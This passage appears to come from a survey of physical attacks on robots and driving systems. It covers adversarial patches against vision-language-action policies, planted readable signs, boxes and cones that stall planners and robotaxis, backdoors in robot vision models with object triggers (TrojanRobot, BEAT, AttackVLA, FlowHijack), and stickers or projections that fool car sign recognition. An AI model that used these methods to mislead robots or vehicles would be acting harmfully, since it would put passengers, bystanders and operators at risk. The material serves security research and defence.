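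Patch size is unlikely to be the main reason, since patches of about 5% nearly always stopped VLAs from completing their tasks. What counts as a successful attack probably matters more. A grasp can fail if the arm is slightly off, so almost any disturbance helps the attacker, whereas a choice between two roofs changes only if the disturbance is large enough to reverse it. The tests also don't compare patches and signs on the same model, because CHAI's success rates come from GPT-4o and InternVL.

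Gradients had also added little when Burbano and colleagues used them on a readable sign. With the wording fixed, they had only ten numbers to adjust, six for two colours and four for the sign's size, angle and position, whereas a patch has thousands. Gradients are hard to use on wording because software cannot change a word by a small amount, as it can a square's colour.

### What each method offers an attacker

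| | Readable sign against a planner | Adversarial patch against a VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Little for a good handwritten note; the prompt and many queries for CHAI | The model's parameters, about 200,000 queries, or a similar model's parameters |
| Transfer across models | Uneven, since some notes work on one model and fail on another | Shown for four other policies on one benchmark |
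| Conspicuousness | Anyone who knows the language can understand it | No visible meaning, but often a large or odd pattern |
| Control over the action | Can name an object, a place or an action | Task failure, a choice of which object to mishandle, or one repeated movement |
| Traces in logs | Legible words in the images, and often a mention in the written plan | A pattern in the images, and often no written plan |
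| Defences | Text recognition, and rules about whose text counts | Training on patched pictures; blurring and compression do little |

A sign is easier to make than a patch and gives the attacker more control, so it is more practical against a robot that plans in words. A patch suits an attacker who wants a robot to fail without bystanders understanding why.

Filters for suspicious text cannot detect a patch that has no text, and simple image processing doesn't remove the patch's effect. When Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred the pictures before OpenVLA saw them, the failure rate fell only from 81% to about 80%. Han and colleagues used heavier compression, and OpenVLA still failed 90% of its tasks.

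After an accident, an investigator could read a planted sign in the stored images but might take a natural-looking patch for a poster. Because errors continue after a patch is gone, images from the moment of a collision may not show it, so the investigator would need earlier images too. A patch aimed at a planner can be easier to notice. In one of CHAI's landing examples, the model's scene description contained stray symbols and a meaningless syllable.

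### Whether VLAs obey written words at all

The evidence for readable signs comes mainly from VLMs that answer or plan in text. A VLA might not respond to a sign because language in general has little effect on its actions. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested how far robot policies follow their typed instructions. They kept each scene the same and asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach.

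The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot went for each object.

| Policy and setting | Object now requested | Object in the original instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM, LIBERO | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The policies were trained on data in which a scene often appears with only one task, so they could infer the task from the image. Language still had some effect, since replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence reduced success on the Goal tasks from about 97% to between 4% and 12%. The name of the requested object could also be recovered from the models' internal values, although it rarely determined which object the robot took.

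If a typed command for another object seldom changes what these robots do, a sign with the same words seems unlikely to change it either. A hierarchical system might have some protection for the same reason. A sign could cause its planning model to name the wrong object, but the policy that moves the arm might still take the usual one. That would be a poor safeguard, because the robot would fail to follow its operator's corrections just as often.

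Jiang and colleagues found that pictures contribute far more to these policies' movements than typed instructions do. A sign reaches the model through the picture, so it could still disturb the robot as an unfamiliar object even if the model never used its words. Future VLAs that follow instructions better might also be more likely to obey signs, unless their developers teach them to distinguish the operator's words from a stranger's.

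These experiments changed the typed instruction but not the scene, and the patch studies used patterns and pictures instead of written commands, so neither provides direct evidence on whether a VLA follows a planted sign. A suitable test would put four cards of the same size in the same place in turn: one naming another object, one with irrelevant words, one with a random pattern and one blank. If the robot took the named object more often with the first card than with the others, the words themselves would be having an effect.

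## Ordinary objects used as obstacles or triggers

A cardboard box or parked bicycle can stop a robot even with no words or pattern printed on it. In some cases, the robot's planning rules are so cautious that they treat harmless objects as obstacles, so anyone can stop it by placing one nearby. In others, the attacker must first tamper with the robot's software to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an everyday object then triggers.

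### Boxes beside an empty lane

In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues looked for excessive caution in the behavioural planners of two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. The planner decides whether a car keeps driving, stops or changes lanes, and in both systems it consisted of hand-written rules rather than a VLM. The researchers call the attack "semantic denial of service" because the program runs normally but its decisions are so cautious that the car cannot complete its trip.

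One rule in Apollo checks whether the lane is wide enough. The planner keeps 0.4 metres clear of every stationary object at the side and compares the remaining width with that of the car, 2.11 metres. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, with a box touching the outside of each line, the remaining width is

$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ m} < 2.11 \text{ m}.$$

A planner can treat an empty lane as blocked even when the car would fit with 59 centimetres to spare. On a single-lane road, the car then stops and doesn't start again. Autoware keeps 1.2 metres clear, so two boxes can block a single-lane road up to 4.35 metres wide. If the road is 2.7 metres wide, each box could stand more than 80 centimetres outside the edge of the road.

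### How the search finds such objects

Wan and colleagues built a tool called PlanFuzz to find these flaws automatically. A car should stop for a box in its path, so they had to define "too cautious", which they did with rules based on ordinary driving norms. Under one rule, a car following a lane should keep going if every added object is stationary and outside the lane. PlanFuzz reports a flaw when the planner breaks a rule.

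PlanFuzz starts with driving scenes recorded in a simulator and adds objects at random. It moves any object that breaks the conditions to the nearest permitted place, so a box in the lane ends up just outside it. It then runs the planner, keeps the scenes that come closest to a wrong decision, and alters and recombines them.

The planner's decision stays the same for most arrangements, so it gives the search little guidance on its own. PlanFuzz therefore also uses the numbers that the planner's code compares. The worked example below applies Apollo's rule to a 2.7-metre lane with one box already touching the left line.

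| Distance of the right-hand box from the lane | Width the planner computes | Width to spare | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 2.30 m | 0.19 m | Drive |
| 0.3 m | 2.20 m | 0.09 m | Drive |
| 0.1 m | 2.00 m | −0.11 m | Stop |

The first two positions lead to the same decision, but the shrinking margin shows that moving the box inwards brings the planner closer to stopping. In a comparison on scenes known to lead to flaws, PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each flaw. Random sampling without this measure took about 4.5 times as long, and a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

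### What the search found

PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Stationary objects can trigger five of them, while the other four need a pedestrian or another vehicle.

One of the five flaws affects four-way stops, where Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived first. It also waits for any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane to leave, even one parked off the road. With two parked bicycles, none of the planner's time limits ended the wait. Another flaw makes Apollo abandon a lane change when a car follows closely behind, because the planner can treat the neighbouring lane as occupied even when it is empty.

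The researchers tried three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software. The Autoware car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and had not moved after half an hour, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it never would. For a test with real sensors, a person drove a car between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park, and the researchers ran Autoware on the recordings. The software output a decision to stop in every frame. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the rule, but it doesn't show how a car driven by Autoware would have behaved, because the software never controlled the car.

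PlanFuzz requires the planner's source code, but someone who already knows about a flaw may need only two boxes and a narrow road to exploit it. The Apollo flaws were still in version 6.0, the latest at the time. Robotaxi companies keep their planners private, so these results don't show whether their cars have the same flaws.

Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to overcautious settings or logic, and one to a probable programming mistake. The eight are hard to fix because a smaller safety margin would leave less room around a real hazard. The researchers suggest shrinking the margin at low speed, which might let a car drive slowly past the boxes, but they did not test this.

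### Traffic cones on robotaxis

*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023), published in July 2023, describes a video by Safe Street Rebel, an activist group opposed to the expansion of robotaxi services. The video shows people disabling the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR story from that August, describes an incident in which two people checked that a car was empty and put a cone on its hood. The car's lights started flashing orange and it stopped moving. The group had done this dozens of times over several months, and a car would normally stay put until someone removed the cone.

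It is unclear why a cone on the hood stops the car. Mission Local reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but neither company answered NPR's questions about the cause. The cone might instead have blocked a sensor or triggered a rule about objects touching the car. Stopping is easier to justify here than in Wan and colleagues' tests, because a car with something on its hood is in an abnormal situation.

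Stopping a driverless car with cones takes seconds and costs almost nothing, but the company may have to send someone to the car. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that a man surrounded Waymo cars with cones and threw eggs at them about 30 times. Waymo put its costs at about $2,000, or less than $70 per incident, and prosecutors declined to bring charges because the cars weren't damaged. He first stopped his own car in front of each taxi, so his car, rather than the cones, may have kept it from moving.

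A stopped car can still put people at risk, depending on where it stops and who is nearby. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo with three passengers inside. Waymo's support staff told them to stay in the car, and nobody took remote control of it. The car drove away after about six minutes, once the man had moved far enough away. He used no object, but the car kept the passengers there because it stayed still to avoid hitting him.

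Cars also get stuck when nobody is attacking them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stalled Waymos blocked streets, according to Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026). Wan and colleagues describe an earlier Waymo trip delayed for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking the road. Remote operators intervened twice and made the problem worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

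Making the cars less sensitive to cones could be more dangerous, because cones often mark places where people are working. In *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026), a passenger says his Waymo drove through the cones of a motorway work zone and then sped up. This is one passenger's account.

### A hidden behaviour with an object as its switch

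In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains a model to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. For a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the usual training goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(\mathcal{A}(x)), y_t)\right].$$

The loss $L$ measures how far an output is from the desired one. The first term trains the model to give the correct answer $y$ for an ordinary input $x$. The second trains it to give the attacker's answer $y_t$ for $\mathcal{A}(x)$, the same input with the trigger added, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A buyer who tests the model without the trigger may notice nothing wrong.

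*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack, called TrojanRobot, on a robot arm with separate planning and vision models. GPT-4 Turbo turns the user's command into steps and passes the object names to a VLM, which finds the objects in the camera image. The attacker inserts another VLM between the two models that can change the names.

The researchers photographed scenes with and without the trigger, a yellow CD. They trained the inserted model to pass on the list of objects unchanged when the CD was absent and to move the last name to the front when it was in view. With the CD in view, a robot told to put a pen on a plate tries to put the plate on the pen. The training set had only 270 examples, half of them with the CD.

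A second design replaces the trained model with a large general-purpose VLM that has hidden instructions describing the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to train anything. One version swaps objects as before, another gives every object the same name so that nothing moves, and a third substitutes an object the attacker chooses.

The table gives average percentages over four vision models on a real UR3e arm, with 18 everyday tasks.

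| Attack | User's task completed, trigger absent | Attacker's result, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 59 | not measured |
| Trained model, objects swapped | 53 | 17 |
| Hidden instructions, objects swapped | 50 | 35 |
| Hidden instructions, nothing changes place | 59 | 56 |
| Hidden instructions, attacker's object used | 59 | 44 |

In simulators, the three attacks with hidden instructions succeeded in 86% to 90% of cases. The real arm failed 41% of its tasks even without an attack, so some attacks probably failed because of ordinary mistakes in finding or handling objects. Ordinary failures may also have raised the 56% figure, since an arm that fails to pick anything up leaves everything in place. There is no comparison with an unmodified robot that has the trigger object in view.

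The triggers were unreliable. In separate tests on still pictures with the CD, the trained model gave the attacker's answer for just over 40% of those taken at camera angles up to 30 degrees and for none taken above 60 degrees. When given hidden instructions, GPT-4o sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for the blue block that served as a trigger. Such a mistake could expose a backdoor, but it could also cause an accident when the attacker is not nearby.

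The attacker needs to supply or alter part of the robot's software, which is far more access than someone with a box or a note has, though Wang, Pan and colleagues stress that the attacker needs no access to the robot's own models or their training data. Someone with that access could change the robot's commands without any trigger, but the trigger keeps the attack hidden during testing and lets a person near the robot choose when it happens, without a network connection.

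### Backdoors in embodied agents and VLAs

An attacker can also put the backdoor in a model that others download. In the scenario in *BEAT* (2025), the attacker further trains a VLM that controls an embodied agent and publishes it as an ordinary improved version. The trigger is an object such as a knife in the agent's view. If $\hat{t}$ is the first step at which the object appears, the agent chooses its action $a_t$ from

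$$a_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{benign}}, & t < \hat{t}, \\ \pi^{\text{attack}}, & t \geq \hat{t}. \end{cases}$$

Under this definition, the agent never returns to its normal policy $\pi^{\text{benign}}$ during the task, even if the knife goes out of view. Pictures from the moment of harm may therefore not show the trigger, as with a patch that someone has removed.

*AttackVLA* (2025) applies the idea to VLAs, in simulation and on physical robots. Its backdoor needs both a particular object in the scene and a matching phrase in the instruction, so a stranger who can only leave the object can't activate it alone. During training, the researchers replaced the correct movements in the triggered examples with a long sequence of movements they chose. They argue that this gives more control than attacking a finished model, because a backdoor can teach a robot an action it couldn't otherwise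 perform.

*FlowHijack* (2026) uses triggers that would attract even less attention, such as a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. It targets VLAs that generate continuous movements. It uses visual triggers because VLAs often respond more to images than to small changes in wording, an observation that fits Jiang and colleagues' results. A buyer could hardly test every ordinary object that might be a trigger, so for these attacks, checking where a model came from may be more practical than searching for its trigger.

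Gong and colleagues classify a poisoned VLA as a risk in the model itself and a tampered robot software package as a risk in the supply chain. This distinction helps in choosing a defence. Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor stored in a model's parameters, though it only reduced the response of TrojanRobot's trained model from 31% to 27%. Such training can't remove hidden instructions in a separate program, so someone would have to find them by inspecting the whole system.

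### Telling an attack from ordinary brittleness

A robot can also fail because its surroundings differ from those in its training, even without a backdoor or an attacker. In Han and colleagues' tests, an ordinary picture made OpenVLA fail more often. Jiang and colleagues found a tendency to infer the task from the scene. An attacker might exploit this by arranging familiar objects to suggest the wrong task, though neither study tested that.

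Wan and colleagues count a failure as a security flaw if an attacker can cause it with things that are easy to control, such as boxes or bicycles, but not if it depends on the weather or the shape of a building. The same failure may happen by accident, but an attacker can repeat it and choose a place where it does more harm, such as the road outside a fire station. This criterion identifies weaknesses worth fixing, but it can't show that a particular incident was deliberate, because two residents who park their bicycles at a junction could stop a self-driving car in the same way.

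A backdoor is easier to distinguish from brittleness if investigators can get a clean copy of the robot's software. They could run both versions on the same scene, then replace the suspected trigger with similar objects. If only the installed version changes its behaviour, and only for one kind of object, someone has probably tampered with the software. If the clean copy also fails, and with many unfamiliar objects, brittleness is more likely. Even a confirmed backdoor wouldn't prove that the person who left the object knew about it, since the trigger may be something as common as a houseplant.

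## Comparison with altered road signs and lane markings

Researchers were altering road signs to mislead cars years before anyone tried using planted signs to mislead robots that plan in language. They have tested these road attacks on cars that people can buy. Some attacks change which sign a car recognises, some hide a sign or make the car detect one that isn't there, and others shift the lane that the car follows. Attacks that fooled a recognition model often failed against a whole car.

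### Stickers that turn a stop sign into a speed limit

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on sign classifiers, which receive a picture of one sign and pick its type from a fixed list. The researchers computed black and white stickers that led a classifier to label a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They shaped the stickers like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs.

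The software looked for the colour change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to the sticker areas, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS is a printability score that grows when the design uses colours a printer can't reproduce. The last term measures how far the output of the classifier $f$ is from the attacker's label $y^*$, averaged over photographs $x_i$ of the sign at different distances and angles. $T_i$ rotates and scales the stickers to match each photograph. This averaging is a form of expectation over transformation, but it uses real photographs as well as simulated changes.

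To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the software alter any part of the sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes were concentrated where the classifier was most sensitive, so the researchers put the stickers there.

The table shows how often two classifiers gave the label the attacker wanted. The laboratory tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the road tests, the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame of a phone video.

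| Alteration and classifier | Laboratory | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers forming graffiti words, LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers, LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

A photograph counted only if the classifier had correctly identified the unaltered sign from the same position, so these errors are due to the alterations. But the researchers had built both classifiers, had white-box access to them, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the black and white stickers produced the attacker's label in about 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other. The classifiers still failed to recognise the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, which may be dangerous even without the attacker's label.

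### The dispute over distance and cropping

Months before that paper was finalized, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks would fail against a moving car. They reasoned that a pattern may mislead a model from one distance, but the car photographs the sign from many distances and the model will identify it correctly from most of them.

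Researchers printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they treated as equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres. They then ran the photos through YOLO, a detector that has to find signs in a whole picture as well as identify them. With one type of alteration, YOLO found 45% as many altered signs as clean ones at 0.5 metres and 96% as many at 1.5 metres.

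The result is weaker than it looks because YOLO detected only 28% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. The attack didn't always weaken with distance, since one coarser pattern, which the researchers had computed against a classifier, hid the sign better from further away. The researchers fitted each pattern to a single picture, whereas Eykholt and colleagues averaged over many views.

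In October 2017, Lu's group published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* in response to the sticker attack. They ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' own photographs and videos, and both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues attributed this to the hand cropping. Cropping each picture to the edges of the sign and resizing it makes a sign seen from 5 metres look much like one seen from 20, which removes most of the effect of distance before the classifier processes the picture. A detector draws its own box around the sign, rarely exactly, so the pattern shifts inside the box. The classifiers also worked on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the stickers had fewer pixels to counteract.

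They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign. In December 2017, three of them reported doing so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their patterns misled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, including on physical objects, although the alterations had to be large. By then, Eykholt and colleagues had extended their own method to YOLO.

The forecast that changing distance would make these attacks harmless was therefore wrong, though the criticism of the test was right. Attacking one component under controlled conditions had shown little about the effect on the next one.

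### Attacks on cars and driver-assistance systems

Other groups tested their attacks directly on products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The attack was black-box, and its designers made the changes hard for people to see.

In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, Tencent's Keen Security Lab (2019) put three small stickers on the road at a junction. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot identified them as part of a lane line and steered towards the oncoming lane. Attempts to hide a real lane line required much more conspicuous changes. The stickers worked without a message or elaborate pattern because the car's lane-keeping system treated a few marks in a row as a lane.

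*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (McAfee, 2020) describes a test in which a short strip of black tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera in 2016 Tesla models read the sign as 85 mph, and a cruise-control feature that took its speed from the sign accelerated the car until the tester braked. A newer Mobileye camera did not misread the altered sign. A hurried human driver might also misread it, but few would speed up to 85 on a 35 mph road.

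In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected ordinary images of people and road signs, without any computed pattern, or inserted a sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second. A Tesla Model X braked for a projected pedestrian and stopped for a stop sign on the billboard. A Mobileye 630, a camera that warns the driver, gave false alerts. The car's software recognised each image correctly but did not detect that it was only light on a surface. This resembles the planted-sign problem more closely than the stickers do, because better recognition would not have helped.

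In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) used a large patch that looked like a dirty road repair to attack OpenPilot, a lane-centring system that drivers can install in ordinary cars. Each steering error changes what the camera sees next, so they couldn't optimize the patch on a fixed set of pictures. Instead, their software estimated where the car would be after each error and redrew the patch from that position. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases and took 0.9 seconds on average, less time than a driver needs to react. These figures come from simulation, not from tests with a full-size car on a patched road.

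Each of these tests covers one or two systems, and researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. The tests therefore show that products can be vulnerable, but not how many are.

### What happened when one group tested four car models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied that question in recent cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. They named five candidates, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but did not say which one they had left out.

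They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from recognition, including an extension of Eykholt and colleagues' method, and computed each on two public detectors. They then stuck the patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove past. Two of the cars displayed stop signs and three displayed speed limits, with one car doing both. That gave

$$3 \text{ attacks} \times 2 \text{ detectors} \times 5 \text{ car functions} = 30$$

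combinations, each of which they tried three times.

Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 never worked and two worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. Overall, 6.7% of attempts succeeded, although the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when their patterns were transferred from one research model to another. One of the two successful attacks had a rate of only 18.9% in that earlier setting, so neither high nor low rates on research models reliably predicted the results on these cars. A different attack had reportedly fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars tested here.

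Maps can't explain the failures, because no map contains a sign that someone has just put on a car park roof. Wang and colleagues also found no indication in the tested brands' manuals or websites that their sign recognition uses anything except the camera.

### How remembering a sign changes the odds

This seems to be partly because most of the cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four models still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking discards an object within about three seconds after it disappears from view, but these cars stored the sign's type and position until they had passed it.

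A car with this memory doesn't need to see a sign in most frames. Suppose it gets $m$ separate chances to detect the sign on its approach. An attack that hides a real sign has to succeed every time, while one that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - q_j).$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the probabilities that the hiding attack and the appearing attack succeed at moment $j$. The number of moments is $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is how long the car must detect a sign to store it in memory. The table gives the results for $m = 5$.

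| Success at each chance | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77.4% | almost 100% |

An attack's average success over all frames does not show whether the car would spot the sign at some point as it approaches. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the published attacks with white-box access to the detector, one of them hid a stop sign in 57% of frames. It worked in practically every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would have spotted the sign at close range. Its estimated success against a car that remembers the signs it has detected was 6.6%. Another method, which can both hide and create signs, had estimated success rates of 12% for hiding and 64% for creating when tested on unfamiliar detectors.

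Hiding a sign is probably easier than the formula implies, because it treats the chances as independent when successive views of a sign are alike. The road tests may also have been unusually hard on the attacker, because the researchers drove at 5 mph for safety. A car that needs one second to remember a sign would get about 22 chances over 50 metres at that speed, compared with four or five at 25 mph. By the same formula, a patch that works 90% of the time at each chance would keep the sign hidden for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 60% of the time at 25 mph.

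Memory can't be the full explanation either. The car that showed no memory also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, presumably because patterns computed on a public detector didn't work on the car's own. Wang and colleagues never tried appearing attacks on the four cars, so the high figures for false signs are estimates. Nassi and colleagues' billboard is better evidence on false signs, since an image shown for a fraction of a second stopped a Tesla.

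The effect of stickers that change one sign into another also depends on whether the car lets a later reading replace an earlier one, a design choice that Wang and colleagues describe but did not test. If it does, the reading taken closest to a speed-limit sign decides the outcome. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, where the stickers look small.

### Tests from 2026

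Driving systems built on VLMs can take in the whole scene and explain their choices, which might have made them harder to mislead. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial patches on three of these systems in the CARLA driving simulator: OmniDrive, LeapVAD and Dolphins, which *ADVEDM* also attacked. The patches had no readable text and filled advertising spaces beside the road.

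In one scene, a patch of about 1 square metre on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating while a pedestrian used a crossing ahead of the car. In the other, a billboard 2 metres wide beside a motorway was meant to make the model recommend turning right, where there was a concrete barrier. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each model made the recommendation the attacker wanted.

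| System | No attack, both scenes | Patch at the crossing | Patch on the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8 | 73.1 | 79.2 |
| OmniDrive | 5.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 |
| LeapVAD | 6.3 | 68.4 | 81.7 |

The wrong recommendations lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average, at two frames per second. Requiring a few consecutive frames to agree removes brief errors, but it would not have removed these.

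The patches also changed the models' descriptions. Dolphins mentioned a pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and in 21% with it. Under attack, LeapVAD mentioned one in 48% of frames and recommended accelerating in 68%, so it must have done both in at least 16%. However, the search for pedestrians also counted the word "crossing", which would appear in a description of an empty crossing. The overlap may therefore not be another case, like GPT-4o with the parked robotic car in *CHAI*, of a model recognizing a danger and driving on.

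Fernandez and colleagues scored recommendations and did not report collisions. They also report no test with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern in the same space, which matters because a random pattern considerably impaired some robot controllers. The attack is black-box but needs many queries. They report about 6,000 per patch, but testing each candidate under five random changes, as they describe, would take about 30,000. They name only Dolphins as the model the search queried, so it isn't clear whether they made separate patches for the other two. If they didn't, the patches transferred remarkably well.

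*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reports that patches on road signs can also mislead such models. The paper's defence finds a suspicious region and covers it in grey, but it improved results against local patches by only 3.8% on average.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) reports an August 2026 test that updates the original sticker method. The team covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign with two printed horizontal bars and photographed it from four distances. Four conventional sign classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after a new form of training.

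During training, the classifiers learn to match each picture of a sign with a written description of that type of sign, so their answers depend on its shape, colours and wording. The trained classifiers run as fast as before and contain no language model, and no language model does any driving in this test.

Sixteen photographs of one altered sign are too few to measure the improvement. On two large collections of digitally altered signs, the same training raised accuracy against this kind of patch by only 2 to 8 percentage points, compared with 37.5 in the printed test. The camera was at most 4.6 metres from the sign, a distance a car at 25 mph covers in 0.4 seconds, so the photographs provide little evidence about the part of the approach when the car has to decide. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also note that the patches were computed against other classifiers, and an attacker who targeted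 the retrained ones might do better. Still, the six correct readings show that ordinary classifiers remain easy to mislead nine years after the first stickers.

### How cars and robots differ

| | Altered signs and markings against cars | Planted signs against robots |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Another sign from a fixed list, a false lane, braking or speeding up | Any object, place or task that the robot can name and carry out |
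| Dependence on one model | Strong for computed patterns, weak for projected images of real things | Uneven, though some plain wordings worked on several models |
| What bystanders see | Graffiti, dirt, a strip of tape or an advertisement | A message that they can read |
| Independent checks | Maps, distance sensors and standard sign designs, where the maker uses them | Distance sensors for obstacles, but rarely a record of which notices are genuine |
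| Evidence from products | Tests on Tesla and Mobileye systems and on four recent car models | Commercial VLMs inside robots that researchers set up themselves |

The two kinds of attack differ most clearly in the range of actions they can cause. One of Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers recognized 17 types of sign, so a sticker could at worst make it mistake one type for another. A note at the fruit-sorting table could name any basket. VLM driving systems fall between the two. The signs in *CHAI* were readable, but the car could still only stop, go or turn. A wider range of actions doesn't always mean greater danger, because a car that ignores a stop sign can kill someone, while most robot arms can't do much harm when sorting fruit.

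The difference hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to stop the vehicle, because a projected pedestrian, boxes beside a lane and a cone on the bonnet all work.

Bystanders are more likely to notice a planted sign than a sticker that passes for vandalism, but they may not object to it. A notice that a basket is out of service looks like something a colleague would write, and people have no reason to wonder how a robot will interpret it. Someone who sees tape on a speed-limit sign at least knows it shouldn't be there.

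### Which lessons carry over

The 28 failures in Wang and colleagues' tests are less reassuring about robots' security than they might seem, because the patterns were fitted to the internal calculations of one detector and tested on a different one. A sentence in plain English doesn't depend on those calculations, and the note written in the operator's name often worked on three models from three companies. The failures are more relevant to meaningless patches aimed at an unfamiliar robot.

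The effect of sign memory does carry over to robots, and it helps an attacker who plants a sign. As with a false road sign, one successful reading can be enough if the robot stores what it read. The simulated household robot, for example, recorded a mislabelled sticker on its map and came back for it later. Memory hinders an attacker who covers up a genuine warning, because a robot that remembers well needs only one clear view of it. Designers who give robots longer memories should expect both effects, and could require more evidence before storing an instruction than before storing a hazard.

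Lu and colleagues' criticism of cropping also applies to tests of planted signs. Most of these tests still score a model's answers rather than a robot's behaviour, so they are about as far along as tests of altered road signs were in 2017. Success rates may fall when researchers test complete robots, as they did for cars, unless repeated exposure to the same note offsets the drop.

Cars have two safeguards that robots mostly lack. Road authorities fix the shape, colour, size and position of traffic signs, so a car maker can program its software to ignore a stop sign inside an advertisement. Signs in buildings follow no such standard, and a real wet-floor notice may be handwritten on a sheet of paper. Most of the cars in these tests also had a driver who could brake, as McAfee's tester did, while a robot working alone at night has nobody to overrule it.

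Maps and extra sensors can verify only some of the information that a car or robot reads from its surroundings. A car can check a map to see whether a junction has a stop sign, and radar can show that nobody is standing where a projector has drawn a pedestrian. A robot's distance sensor can check whether a doorway is blocked, but not whether the operator wants the fruit in a different basket. An employer could give its robots a list of a building's permanent notices, but the list would omit temporary ones, which are often the most important warnings on the day.

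## How one planted sign affects every robot that passes

A planted sign can affect every robot that reads it, so the number of robots affected grows with the robot traffic past the sign and the time it stays up. The sign works only where someone left it, whereas an attacker who takes over a robot's command channel can misdirect that one robot wherever it goes.

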